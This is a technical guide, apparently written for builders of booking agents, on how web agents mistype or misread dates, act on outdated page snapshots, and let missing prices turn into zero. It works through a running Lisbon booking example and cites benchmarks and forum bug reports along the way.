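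A field may also contain a date before the agent touches it. Hassell Inclusion's *Is input type=”date” ready for use in accessible websites?* gives sample code for a field that starts with a default date and accepts only dates in the four weeks after it. If the agent tries to fill in such a field and fails, the default stays in place.

### Text fields

Many sites use an ordinary text field for dates and interpret the entry with their own script. The browser can't help because it can't detect which format the site requires. Microsoft's *&lt;input type="date"&gt;* lists six common formats, including dd/mm/yyyy and mm/dd/yyyy, which can't be told apart when the day is 12 or lower.

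1Password, a password manager that also fills in personal details, has entered birthdays in the wrong order on some web forms. In *Birthday autofill reverses month/day*, shammer64 reported around March 2026 that a birthday stored as 07/04/2025 appeared on web forms as 04/07/2025. A moderator from the company reproduced the error on an American optician's insurance form and confirmed that when a date field is of type "text" instead of "date", 1Password enters the day first, whatever order the site uses. In an earlier thread, *Birthdate Format Incorrect*, Steamboater described the same fault, and a 1Password employee traced it to the same type of field.

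When an agent works in a traveller's own browser, a password manager may already have filled in the passengers' details. A swapped date of birth is easy to miss because nearly all swapped dates are plausible birthdays. The agent should compare any date of birth already filled in with the traveller's records, even though it didn't enter the date.

People also make mistakes when a date format is unexpected. In *Date INPUT field is wrongly displayed in US date format*, includearmscried reports that 1Password's own entry field showed dates in American order on a Mac with Australian settings. The user entered one date wrongly, which led to an error in a flight booking.

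Booking software can misread dates that it has written itself. In February 2023, a hotel-booking plugin for WordPress did this in browsers set to British English. To get today's date, its script converted the date to text and then passed the text to the browser's date parser. On 5 February the text was 05/02/2023, which the parser read as 2 May, so the script's date was 86 days ahead. The code worked in browsers set to American English, which explains why some users could not reproduce the fault. The fix was to stop converting the date to text.

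For dates from the 13th of each month onward, that fault would instead have made the parser fail, because a date like 13/02/2023 has no month-first reading. This happened to renoized with a plugin that lists tour dates. Of two test dates, 21/05/2018 disappeared from the site while 10/06/2018 was still there, presumably as 6 October. The missing date led renoized to the cause, whereas with only the second date the page would have looked fine.

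To fill in a text field correctly, an agent first has to find out which date format the site uses. The label or the grey sample text in the box may show it, for example "MM/DD/YYYY". The agent types the date in that format and then leaves the field, because many scripts don't parse the text until it does. It can then look elsewhere on the page for the date as the site parsed it.

Switching to ISO dates does not work on every form. sreenu539 (2023), in *Issue*, described a date field in Adobe's website software that changed typed dates such as 2023-08-25 and 08-23-2020 to 20 January 2001. The site had set the field to display dates with the month in words, such as "August 25, 2023". An agent that always types ISO dates would have entered a date more than twenty years in the past. A hotel's form would probably reject that date, but a date-of-birth form might accept it.

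Parsers also vary in how much they can handle. *PRIMETIME* tested six rule-based libraries on dates in unusual formats, and the best got 36% right. All six compare the text with a fixed list of patterns, so an unfamiliar separator, an ending such as the "nd" in "22nd", or a time without minutes, such as "1 PM", can prevent a match. Few booking forms have to handle text that messy, but an agent should still avoid "March 5th" when the form asks for a plainer format.

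If the site accepts it, "5 Mar 2027" is the safest format to type, because nobody can mistake the month for the day. Writing the month as a word also helps language models. *DateLogicQA* (2024) tested 12 models, all now old. They did best on dates with an abbreviated month name and a clear layout, answering 57% correctly, compared with 31% for a format that numbers the days of the year from 1 to 365.

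Two-digit years also make dates ambiguous. The text 05/03/27 could mean 5 March 2027, 3 May 2027 or, with the year first, 27 March 2005. The century is also unclear. Python's standard date functions read a birth year of "55" as 2055, while Chrome's parser reads it as 1955. A form that rejects future birth dates will catch the 2055 error, but the agent can avoid the ambiguity by typing all four digits wherever the field allows it.

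Sometimes the form loses the date. The user levanier reported that a WordPress booking calendar sent e-mails with an arrival date of 30 November 1999, whichever date the guest had chosen. An empty date seems to have caused this. WordPress plugins are written in PHP, where one common function treats year 0 as 2000, month 0 as the previous December and day 0 as the last day of the month before that, which gives 30 November 1999. Other sites show a price of zero when the date is invalid.

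### How many swaps go unnoticed

Swapping the day and month gives a valid date only if the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 144 dates a year (12 × 12). On 12 of these, such as 5 May, the day and month are the same number, so the swap changes nothing. The other 132, or 36% of a 365-day year, become a different valid date without triggering an error. On the remaining 221 dates, the day is 13 or higher, and a strict parser rejects it as a month.

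Swapping the day and month can produce a past date, which most booking sites refuse. On 1 June 2027, for example, a request for 3 September would become 9 March and fail. But the Lisbon travellers are booking in December 2026 for the following year, so all 132 swaps give future dates.

For the hotel, swapping the day and month would turn the stay from 5 to 8 March into one from 3 May to 3 August. An agent will notice the error if it compares the resulting 92 nights with the three requested. This check works for every short stay within one calendar month, because the swap turns the two days into two different months, so even a single night becomes at least 28. If the departure falls on the 13th or later, the parser rejects the swapped date and the error is visible.

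For a one-way flight, a doctor's appointment or a table at a restaurant, the agent can compare weekdays instead. 5 March 2027 is a Friday and 3 May is a Monday, so a page that shows "Mon" beside the date reveals the swap. In 2027 this check catches 120 of the 132 swaps. The 12 dates it misses form six pairs, in which both dates fall on the same weekday:

| Date | Becomes, and the other way round | Weekday in 2027 |
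|---|---|---|
| 7 January | 1 July | Thursday |
| 11 January | 1 November | Monday |
| 8 February | 2 August | Monday |
| 12 March | 3 December | Friday |
| 9 May | 5 September | Sunday |
| 11 July | 7 November | Sunday |

The same six pairs coincide in every year that isn't a leap year. Leap years also have six, three of them different.

Tests can miss swaps of day and month if they only use dates like 21 August, where the day can't be read as a month. Scores on date questions can hide swaps too. The marking rules in *Date Fragments* (2025) accept every valid reading of an ambiguous date. That is fair when the question gives no hint of the order, but a model that always puts the month first loses no marks for it.

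### Clickable calendars

With a clickable calendar, the agent doesn't have to type a date, so the order of day and month doesn't matter. But the agent still has to go to the right month and choose the right day.

Awadallah and colleagues published a complete run in which one of their agents searched the travel site Orbitz for a hotel room from 30 October to 2 November. The agent opened the calendar, clicked the next-month arrow four times to reach October, and then clicked the two days. It entered the dates correctly and reported that the hotel was sold out. But each click specified only a position on the screen, not a month or year, so if one click on the arrow had failed, the same plan would have led to the wrong month. The risk grows with the number of months to click through, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a revised set of tests for web agents, points out that more months also make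 a task harder.

Such an error would be hard to notice with the Lisbon dates. From December, the agent has to click the arrow three times to reach March. If one click doesn't register, the calendar stops at February. February 2027 has exactly 28 days, so each of its dates falls on the same weekday as the same date in March. The agent would book three nights, from Friday 5 to Monday 8 February. The weekdays and the number of nights would be right, and only the month would be wrong.

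Many calendars also fill the empty cells at the edges with days from the months before and after. A six-row calendar for March 2027 also shows the first days of April, including a second 5 and a second 8. These extra days are often grey, which a model may miss in a screenshot, and a text snapshot may not include the colour. On some sites they are clickable.

*MobiFlow* (2026), a set of tests on phone apps, tells agents to confirm that the calendar shows the right month before choosing a day, and not to click a number merely because it matches. This is sensible advice, but models can ignore warnings, as Han found, so it is safer for the harness to check the month and year in the calendar's heading before it allows the click.

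Choosing the right date is harder when some days are unavailable. *Avenir-Web* (2026) describes an agent that had to book a permit for "next Saturday" on a site for American public lands. It had to find the right Saturday in the calendar grid while ignoring days the site had disabled. It clicked the 31st, found that no permits were left for that day and stopped. Switching to an available Saturday without asking would have been a mistake.

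On a calendar for booking a stay, the first click usually sets the arrival date and the second sets the departure date. If the site has already filled in an arrival date, an agent that clicks 5 March to set the arrival may set the departure instead. The agent should therefore check both dates after each click.

The label on a calendar cell may leave out the year. Jason (2025), in *Playwright fill() function not working on Kendo DatePicker*, wanted to automate tests of a site that used a Telerik date picker. Playwright's recorder produced a click on a cell named "Monday, August 25,", and Jason worried that the test would not work in future. The weekday gives some protection against selecting the wrong year. In 2026, 25 August was a Tuesday, and the old label would not match again until 2031.

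Some calendars are so hard to operate that agents try to bypass them. *ClawBench* (2026), a collection of everyday online tasks, records two attempts to offer meeting times on the scheduling site Doodle. One agent clicked each date from 7 to 10 April, typed the time for each and submitted the form successfully. The other, GPT-5.4, could not find stable controls for the cells in the weekly grid. It tried about a dozen scripts to access the calendar's internal workings, then gave up after 47 turns and told the user it was stuck. If one of its scripts had changed the display without changing the stored dates, the error could have gone unnoticed.

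### Dates that move by a day

A date without a time, such as an arrival date, is the same date everywhere. But many programs store it as a moment in time, usually midnight, and the same moment can fall on different dates in different time zones.

In JavaScript, `new Date('2027-03-05')` means midnight UTC at the start of 5 March. New York is five hours behind UTC at that time of year, so it is still 7 p.m. on 4 March there, and a script that displays the date in local time shows 4 March. The same script shows the correct date in Lisbon, where winter time is the same as UTC, and in Tokyo, where it is already 9 a.m. on 5 March.

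The opposite conversion can produce the wrong date east of Greenwich. If a script stores a guest's choice of 5 March as midnight in Paris and then converts it to UTC, the server receives 4 March, because midnight in Paris is 11 p.m. the previous day in UTC. A site using Lisbon time would send the correct date for a stay in early March but the wrong one for a stay in April, when Lisbon's clocks are an hour ahead of UTC.

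Developers can make this mistake with native date fields. These fields provide the date both as ISO text and as a number of milliseconds. MDN gives the number for 1 June 2017 as 1496275200000, which is exactly midnight UTC. A script that displays this number in New York time shows 31 May.

Telerik's answer to Jason carries the same risk. A staff member suggested two ways to fill in the date picker, and one sets the value to `new Date('2025-08-21')`. On a computer set to New York time, this is 8 p.m. on 20 August. A test written in Europe could pass there but choose the wrong day in a cloud browser running in America.

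The location of an agent's browser can therefore change the date the agent books, even if its instructions and the website stay the same. Developers can reduce the risk by setting the browser to the traveller's time zone. The site then behaves as it would for the traveller, including any errors the traveller would have encountered. The setting does not affect the server.

In April 2025, *Booking Issue since 5.1.0 update* (Byford, 2025) reported a server error of this kind in a hotel plugin for WordPress. In two bookings, the guests chose their dates and paid the correct amount, but the plugin moved their arrival to the following day. One guest selected 1 July, but both the confirmation e-mail and the hotel's records showed 2 July. Restoring the previous version of the plugin solved the problem.

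Later that month, Ryan (2025), in *mphb price period*, found that the same plugin counted six nights between 1 and 8 May instead of seven. Another user found that it also priced a 14-night visit as 13 nights. After that user changed the site's time zone from Paris to UTC, the count and the prices were correct. The changelog from the plugin's maker, MotoPress (2026), lists fixes for time-zone bugs on 5 March, 18 April and 29 April 2025, the last of which was for the number of nights.

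A competing plugin, ThimPress' *WP Hotel Booking*, has moved dates in the other direction. In *Dates get offset after booking a room*, a web developer describes a hotelier who entered telephone bookings by hand and found that the plugin had saved both the arrival and the departure one day early. ThimPress lists a fix for the "wrong day of date range picker" in December 2024, although this may have been a different fault.

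A date can be off by one day because of a time zone, or because the agent clicked the calendar cell beside the right one.

### Checking the date before booking

If an agent types 05/03/2027 into a text field and reads back the same text, this shows that the text arrived and that nothing has rewritten it. It doesn't show whether the site took the date for 5 March or 3 May, because the text would be the same either way. Telerik's other suggestion to Jason includes a check of this kind, in which the test types 08/21/2025, leaves the field and confirms that it still contains 08/21/2025. Such a check would catch a picker that rejects or reformats the text, but not one that swaps the day and month when interpreting it.

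The agent needs to see a date that the site has produced from its own stored value, and the address of the results page is often a good place to look. When a form with a native date field sends its data in the address, the date appears there in ISO form, as in MDN's example `?bday=1955-06-08`. Many sites with other kinds of date field also put ISO dates in their addresses or in hidden fields. If the address contains the wrong date, such as 2027-05-03, the agent can correct it before choosing a flight.

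When the date format is unclear, other dates on the page can help. *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* describes an older method for extracting dates from news, which looks for a date with only one possible reading. If a text contains 12/31/03, the month must come first, so 01/02/03 in the same text is 2 January. If there is no such date, the software assumes the day comes first. On a booking page, an offer "valid until 12/31/2026" could give the same clue, but it is weaker evidence than a date in a single article because the offer and the form may come from different suppliers.

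An agent could also test whether a field puts the day first by typing 25/03/2027, but this is unreliable because some parsers switch the order when a date would otherwise be invalid. With its default settings, Python's dateutil library turns 25/03/2027 into 25 March because there is no 25th month, but it turns 05/03/2027 into 3 May. The agent could then wrongly trust the field with dates whose day and month can be swapped.

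Weekdays and the number of nights are easy to compare, and each check catches errors that the other misses. The following table applies both checks to the Lisbon stay, which should run from Friday 5 to Monday 8 March.

| Error | Dates booked | Weekdays | Nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and month swapped | Mon 3 May to Tue 3 August | Caught | Caught (92) |
| April instead of March | Mon 5 to Thu 8 April | Caught | Missed (3) |
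| February instead of March | Fri 5 to Mon 8 February | Missed | Missed (3) |
| Both dates a day early | Thu 4 to Sun 7 March | Caught | Missed (3) |
| Arrival a day late | Sat 6 to Mon 8 March | Caught | Caught (2) |

The weekday has to come from the site. If the model works out for itself that 5 March is a Friday, it has checked only its own arithmetic. The number of nights should come from the site too, but a mismatch doesn't always mean that the dates are wrong. In Ryan's case, the guest had entered the right dates and the plugin had miscounted the nights. The agent would still have been right to stop, because the price was based on the wrong count.

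The best evidence before payment is a summary page that gives the full date with the month in words. "Friday 5 March 2027" rules out every error in the table, including the one that gets past both checks. The agent should copy the date in its report from that page, not from the request. If the summary shows only 05/03/2027, the agent has to look for a weekday or for an ISO date in the page's address. If it finds neither and the date is one of the 132 ambiguous dates, it should ask the traveller before paying.

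Even if the summary is correct, the server may change the date afterwards. The guests in Byford's report chose the right day and paid the right amount, but their confirmation e-mails showed the wrong day. An agent that stopped reading at the payment page would have told them they were arriving on 1 July, the day they had chosen.

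## Acting on a page that keeps changing

An agent can read a booking page correctly and still act on old information. While the model is generating its next action, a rate may rise, a room may sell out or a banner may push the "Reserve" button down the page. Mismatches can occur in three places: between the snapshot and the live page, between the text a field displays and the value the page's scripts hold, and between the page and the server.

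### The snapshot and the live page

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 as it did ten ordinary computer tasks. The gap between the screenshot and the resulting action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

The screen can change a lot in that time. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, recorded the screen ten times a second while an agent worked through 100 desktop tasks. Based on the changes they recorded, they classed 17.4% of the agent's steps as stale. Many of those changes were probably harmless, since a tool they built to cancel outdated actions cancelled only about three per 100 tasks.

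In the Lisbon example, suppose the snapshot shows the room at €180 a night, which makes the full price €624. While the model is reasoning, the rate goes up to €210. Three nights now cost €630, and the €60 cleaning fee and €24 tax bring the total to €714, which is €14 over the limit. The "Reserve" button hasn't changed, so the agent still clicks it as intended and goes over the budget.

Many harnesses send the model both a page's text and a screenshot, captured a moment apart, so the two can also disagree. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available models on clocks, counters and price tickers from live websites where the text was already out of date when the screenshot was taken. Given both, the models followed the outdated text in 38% to 88% of cases. They could read screenshots well, and gave the right value for at least 94% of a wider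 set of mismatches when shown only the image. There were only 42 outdated examples, from 11 sites, and all four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Telling the model to trust the screenshot did little once it had to act. Zhang and colleagues swapped labels in the page's text in a test on simple web tasks, and models given this instruction still clicked the wrongly labelled element at least 92% of the time. It helped to add a check that compared the chosen element with its picture and searched for a better match if they differed, but 56% to 75% of the actions still failed. A harness can more simply capture the text and image as close together in time as possible, and capture both again if they show different prices.

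Li and Shi (2026) report in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that agents typically take a screenshot every three to five seconds, so a brief notice may never reach the model. On a booking site, that notice might be the only sign that a discount has lapsed. Li and Shi's software samples the screen about three times a second and sends the model frames that differ from the last one it kept. Together with sound and written notes, this raised success on tasks with moving or spoken content by up to 48 percentage points. But the software skips a frame if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. On a 1280 × 720 screen, that is about 9,200 pixels, far more than a new price would normally change.

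### The displayed value and the stored value

Mismatches between the displayed text and the stored value are common in forms built with React. React can keep the stored value in what it calls state and redraw the box from it. When a visitor types, the browser signals an event and React copies the new text into its state, so the two match.

React also records the last value in the box so that it can ignore duplicate events. It keeps this record by substituting its own version of the function that scripts use to set a field's value. When an agent's script writes 2027-03-05 into the box, React's version updates the record but not the state. If the script then signals a change, React compares the box with the record and ignores the event because they match. The box shows 5 March, but the state still holds the old date. Keystrokes work because the browser changes the text without calling React's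 function, so the box and the record differ.

In a demonstration by Rylan, a web developer, a button sets the text in a box by script, but a paragraph that displays React's state keeps the old text. The usual fix is to set the value with the browser's original function and then trigger an input event. Some forms also require the field to gain and lose focus before they treat it as filled in.

*Trigger change event after changing input value using javascript*, a thread on the forum of the charting company Plotly, describes this gap on a site the poster did not own. A script changed a field from 3 to 4 and signalled a change. The field showed 4, but the table that depended on it did not update, and clicking elsewhere on the page reset the field to 3.

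An agent that had read the field back immediately would have seen 4 and continued. As with a typed date, an agent should leave the field first and then check something the page calculates from the value, such as the number of nights. Agents that write their own code need this check most, because they can set a value with one line of script, which is faster than simulating keystrokes but less safe.

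People can run into the same gap without an agent. CozyCal's *Booking page improvements and fixes*, a changelog from an appointment-booking service, describes links that fill in part of a form for the guest. If a link answered a required dropdown, checkbox or date question, the form looked complete but the guest couldn't submit it. CozyCal fixed this by counting those questions as answered. An agent on such a form would find nothing left to fill in. Choosing the same dropdown option again may not help, since browsers signal a change only when the selection differs, so the agent may have to pick another option and then switch back.

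The same update fixed the opposite fault, which let guests submit the form with required text questions left blank. It also stopped links from ticking a consent box or a paid extra for the guest. An agent should therefore check the boxes it never touched as well as the ones it filled in.

### The page and the server

Even when the snapshot, the display and the scripts all match, the data on the server may have changed. Another customer can take the last room, and the page will show this only if its scripts request an update from the server. The server will normally refuse the booking, so the failure is visible. But the agent can still make a silent error by choosing another room, or the same room at a higher rate, without telling the travellers.

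An expired hold can cause the same trouble, and waiting for the travellers to answer a single question could use up much of a ten-minute hold. The agent should collect names, passport numbers and other details before it selects the room, so that it only has to enter them during the hold. The harness can record when the hold began and check its own clock before payment. It shouldn't rely on a countdown in the page, because browsers slow down timers in background tabs. Once a hold has expired, the agent should treat the price and availability as unknown and search again.

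A second tab can change the booking too. Some sites keep the current search in a session, a record on the server that all of the browser's tabs share. Suppose the agent has a stay from 5 to 8 March open in one tab and looks up 12 to 15 March in another to compare prices. When it returns to the first tab, the page still shows 5 to 8 March, but the site may book 12 to 15 March. Reloading the first tab before continuing should reveal the changed dates.

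Sometimes the page never updates. CozyCal reports that on booking pages embedded in other websites, a slow booking could leave the guest on a loading spinner instead of the payment page. Waiting longer would not have helped, and starting again could have created a second booking. CozyCal now shows a "Continue to Payment" button in such cases.

### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues give a precise condition for when a page change leads to a wrong action. Call the page's state *s*<sub>c</sub> when the agent takes its snapshot and *s*<sub>u</sub> when the action runs. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The action goes wrong if

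*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

A change to the page is harmless if the agent's instruction still refers to the same thing, as when a clock on the page moves forward a minute. The change matters when the same instruction now refers to something else. A click at a fixed position could land on another button. If the instruction is to buy at the displayed price, the button may be the same but the price different.

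The DynWeb benchmark has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule, plus five cases on real websites. The changes are of three kinds, all routine on commercial sites.

| Change | Built pages | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel rotates; a late advert pushes a product aside | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon |
| Data | A ticket price rises; a share price falls; an item sells out; an auction bid rises | Apple's share price on Yahoo Finance; Bitcoin's price on CoinMarketCap; a shared Google Sheets file |
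| Expiry | A one-time password expires; a CAPTCHA (a test that blocks automated visitors) times out | None |

In the ticket case, the agent is told to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500, so the agent decides to buy. Before it clicks, the price rises to $700. The click still lands on the right button, but the agent has agreed to pay $100 more than the limit. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent can't discover the mistake there.

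Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and an early version of Browser Use, passed the five layout cases because they clicked on elements instead of screen positions. Their clicks still reached an element that had moved, and usually failed visibly if it had disappeared. Another agent, Midscene, read the page's structure but clicked by position, and it failed the layout cases. Clicking on elements can also go wrong when a site reuses them, as happened with the calendar that changed month.

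All ten agents failed all nine cases of changed data or expiry. An agent can identify the right button and still fail if the price beside it has changed.

These results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does, because the researchers timed the changes on the pages they built to happen while the model was thinking. Some of the real cases were also strict. An agent asked for Apple's share price failed if the price changed before it answered, a test that a person would often fail too. The ticket case is fairer because the user set an explicit limit.

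### Checking for changes before the click

Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy called pre-execution validation, which checks just before an action whether the page has changed since the snapshot. It works as follows:

1. When the harness takes the snapshot, it switches on two monitors that browsers already provide. A `MutationObserver` records elements that scripts add or remove, text they replace, and changes to selected attributes, such as whether a button is disabled. A `ResizeObserver` records visible elements that change size.
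2. The monitors keep recording while the model chooses an action.
3. Just before acting, the harness reads both records.
4. If they are empty, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise it cancels the action and alerts the user.

In the ticket case, the first monitor records that the text "$500" has become "$700", and the harness cancels the purchase.

The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample agent, one of the seven that had failed every case. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as failed if even one run went wrong. Without the check, the agent failed all 14, and a warning in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. With the check, the agent failed none, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

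About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the action. If a price refreshes every 30 seconds, independently of what the agent does, it has about a one in three chance of changing during ten seconds of thinking, but only about a 1 in 230 chance in that last 0.13 seconds. In a further 2,000 trials, the researchers changed the page 10 to 15 seconds after the snapshot, around the time the agent usually acted, and five changes got past the check.

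A failure rate of zero here means the agent took no wrong action, which it can do by stopping. In the password case, stopping avoids submitting an expired code but doesn't log the user in. The researchers also tested the check on only one agent.

### Where the check breaks down

Harmless changes to a page also stop the agent, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a hotel page might have a row of photographs that changes every five seconds. If each new photograph changes the DOM and the model takes ten seconds to choose an action, the harness will cancel every action.

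The check also misses some changes that matter. This is what it would do on the Lisbon page:

| Change after the snapshot | Result | What else would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The rate rises from €180 to €210 | Stops the agent | Reading the total again |
| The photographs change | Stops the agent needlessly | Nothing needed |
| A script resets the guests from 2 to 1 | Can miss it | Reading the field's value again |
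| "Reserve" slides down, keeping its size | Can miss it | Comparing its position |
| Someone else books the room and the page doesn't update | Misses it | Asking the server |

The check can miss a change to the guest count because a field's current value is a property, which a script can change without altering the DOM tree. In a request to change the DOM standard, Bramus (2024) gives the example of ticking a checkbox, which changes a property without `MutationObserver` detecting it. *Listening for Changes To An Element Property* describes the same problem with the text in an input box. A booking script could therefore reset the number of guests, or tick a box for travel insurance, without triggering the check.

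The other monitor, `ResizeObserver`, detects changes in size but not position. A newly inserted banner would show up in the DOM record, but an animation can move a button without adding or resizing any element. An agent that clicks by position would then miss the button. Neither monitor can cover frames from other websites, which often hold the payment fields.

Comparing screenshots doesn't easily solve this problem. Xu proposed a check that compares the area around the click, and then the rest of the screen, with the earlier screenshot, but notes that it can't detect a change that alters no pixels. Su and colleagues tried the check on 49 web tasks with moving content. One model succeeded 33.3% of the time with the check and 39.5% without it, and another succeeded 32.0% of the time with it and 34.7% without it. They blame harmless refreshes that led the check to cancel good clicks. That is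 plausible, but the differences may be due to chance, since a separate set of runs with no check and the same two-second wait also scored 33.3%.

Away from the click, the screenshot check reacts only if more than 0.2% of the pixels change, which is about 4,100 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen. Changing two digits in a price, each 30 × 45 pixels, alters at most 2,700 pixels. The check could therefore stop the agent when an advert changes but not when a price rises.

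Su and colleagues instead trained a small model to monitor the screen and answer fixed questions, such as whether the button is still there and uncovered. Without the check before each action, the share of clicks and similar actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. But the questions in that check mostly concern the area around the click, so the model may miss a new price elsewhere on the page.

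For a booking, it makes more sense to check the facts the decision depends on. Just before the click, the harness can read the dates, number of guests, ticked boxes and total, and compare them with the request. An agent that writes code can put this comparison and the click in one block, so that the click runs only if the total is at most €700. The click will then still run if the photographs change, but not if the total rises to €714. The comparison can't detect a change on the server that the page doesn't show yet.

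Jiang and colleagues suggest that future browsers could close the remaining gap by letting an agent briefly freeze part of a page, or submit a click with a condition that the browser checks as it performs the click.

### Updating the action or starting again

When an agent finds that the page has changed, it can take a new snapshot and ask the model again, but the model needs several more seconds, during which the page can change again. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, compared this approach with keeping the original action and with changing only the detail that was out of date. They ran 100 trials of each approach with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

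| What changes on the screen | Keep the action | Ask the model again | Update the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target moves at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A target moves at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner moves a button once | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

In the first row, the agent always succeeded without asking again but always failed when it did, because the extra delay gave the target time to move out of reach. Asking again worked well when a code changed once and then stayed the same. Updating the detail took about a thousandth of a second, whereas asking again added as much as 6.1 seconds.

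The updates were specific to each task, so a booking harness would need its own rules. If "Reserve" has moved, the harness can adjust the click, and if a login code has changed, it can type the new one. It should not handle a new price this way, because the price may affect whether to book at all. Chen and Wang found the same limit in a trading task. When the signal switched between buying and selling, the agent had to make the decision again. If the Lisbon total rises to €714, the agent should check with the travellers again.

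### Waiting for the right moment

Some snapshots are out of date almost immediately because the harness takes them while the page is still loading. To avoid this, harnesses often pause for a fixed time after each action. Su and colleagues found pauses ranging from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. After a short pause, the snapshot can still show a half-loaded page, while a long pause uses up some of the time for which the site holds a reservation.

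An agent does better to wait for a specific sign that the page is ready. Grafana's *How To Handle Stale or Dynamic Elements After Navigation*, written for website testers, warns that an element may still be missing after the browser has finished loading a page, and advises waiting for that element. The sign must appear only with the answer. On the Lisbon page, the agent could wait for a total for three nights, but not for a "Reserve" button that was there from the start.

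Even simple waiting rules can help. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, 2026) reports that timing failures in automatically written website tests fell from 25% to 5% with added pauses, for instance after the browser moved to a new page or submitted a form. Of all the remaining failures, 42% involved content that the server sent to the page at unpredictable times, which is how some sites deliver new prices. A test counted as successful if 80% of its steps worked, which is a poor standard for a booking because the last step matters most.

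An agent can also wait until the screen stops changing, but a page can look still while the server is working, so harnesses that use this rule have to wait a little longer to be sure. In a comparison by Su and colleagues, an agent using this rule spent 179.8 seconds per task, excluding the model's thinking time. The agent spent 113.1 seconds with the small watching model, which checked whether the page had finished loading and could also interrupt the agent.

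An agent may also have to wait much longer, for example until a cancelled appointment becomes free. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney et al., 2026) tested this kind of waiting with 100 tasks on imitation websites. One version of the agent could only sleep for a chosen time and look again. The other could name a condition to wait for, such as the arrival of a new email. Its tool then compared the page's text once a second and used a model to assess any changes. It also reloaded the page periodically, because some pages don't show changes on the server until they reload.

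With GPT-5.4, the agent that waited for a condition completed 75% of the tasks at a median cost of $0.23, compared with 68% at $1.17 for the agent that slept. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the waiting agent completed 69% at $0.48 and the sleeping agent 56% at $4.65. The sleeping agent did better on standard-length tasks that required it to do something on the site, such as opening messages to check them, completing 60% compared with 50%. Finding an appointment hidden behind a "next week" button would be a task of that kind.

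When it succeeded on the standard-length tasks, the agent that waited for a condition finished a median of 52 seconds after the event, so a faster customer could still take a freed appointment. The agent should finish reloading the page before it starts filling in the form, because a reload can erase what it has entered.

### Checking after the action

A final option is to let the action run and then check the result. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a language model compare the result with what the action was meant to do, and having the agent plan again if they don't match. This requires another snapshot and another model call at each step, and the model's answer can vary from run to run. The check is useful for actions that are easy to undo, such as opening a calendar or choosing a room, but it can't undo a purchase. In the ticket case, the next page wouldn't have shown the problem.

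Agents are also poor at noticing their own navigation mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave three models web tasks of up to six clicks, with a misleading label at the first step and accurate information after that. On tasks that needed at least two steps, models that followed the misleading label recovered at most 3% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but a harness can check for mistakes without relying on the model to notice them. After the agent chooses a room, for example, the harness can read the room's name, the dates and the number of guests from the next page and compare them with the intended booking while the agent can still go back.

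## Checking what the booking will cost

An agent can report the wrong price even when it has the right dates, the right room and an up-to-date page, because it has left a cost out of the total. The Lisbon stay costs €624: €540 for the room, €60 for cleaning and €24 in city tax. If the agent's code fails to read the room price and counts it as zero, the total comes to €84. This is far below the travellers' limit of €700, so the agent goes ahead.

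### How a missing price becomes zero

Suppose an agent writes these lines of JavaScript, the language of scripts in web pages, and runs them just after entering the dates:

```
const nights = (departure - arrival) / 86400000;  // milliseconds to days: 3
const rate   = Number(rateBox.textContent);       // the box is still empty
const total  = rate * nights + 60 + 24;
if (total <= 700) reserve();
```

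The site has requested a rate from its server, but the rate hasn't arrived, so the box holds an empty string. JavaScript's `Number` function converts an empty string to 0. The code therefore charges nothing for the three nights, calculates a total of 84, and reserves the room without raising an error.

JavaScript is meant to work this way. A test in WebKit (2009), the engine of the Safari browser, requires `Number("")` to return 0. According to a copy of the JavaScript reference at the University of New Brunswick, `null`, which programs often use to mean "nothing here", and text containing only spaces also become 0. Ordinary words become `NaN` ("not a number"), as does `undefined`, the value a script gets when it reads a field that doesn't exist.

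NaN is safer than 0 because any sum that includes it is also NaN. But comparing NaN with a price limit always gives false, so the result depends on how the programmer wrote the check. The code above reserves the room only if the total is at most 700, so it does nothing when the total is NaN. If it instead stopped only when the total was above 700, NaN would not stop it, and the agent would book the room without a price.

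Programmers often replace NaN with 0 because "NaN" looks broken on a page. The demonstration code in MDN's *Number.parseFloat()*, which calculates the circumference of a circle, returns 0 when the input isn't a number. Code that reads prices can do the same with `parseFloat(text) || 0`, which gives 0 when there is no number, so a room with an unreadable price appears to be free.

| What happened | What the code has | How it becomes 0 |
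|---|---|---|
| The rate hasn't loaded | Empty text | `Number` returns 0 |
| The extraction tool found no price | `null` | `Number` returns 0 |
| The site renamed the price field | `undefined` | NaN, then the fallback |
| The box contains "from €180" | Text that starts with a word | NaN, then the fallback |
| A date is invalid, so the number of nights is NaN | 180 × NaN | NaN, then the fallback |

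An invalid date can produce a zero even without a fallback. Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format that cannot represent NaN, so JavaScript writes `null` in its place. The receiving script then multiplies €180 by `null` nights and gets 0.

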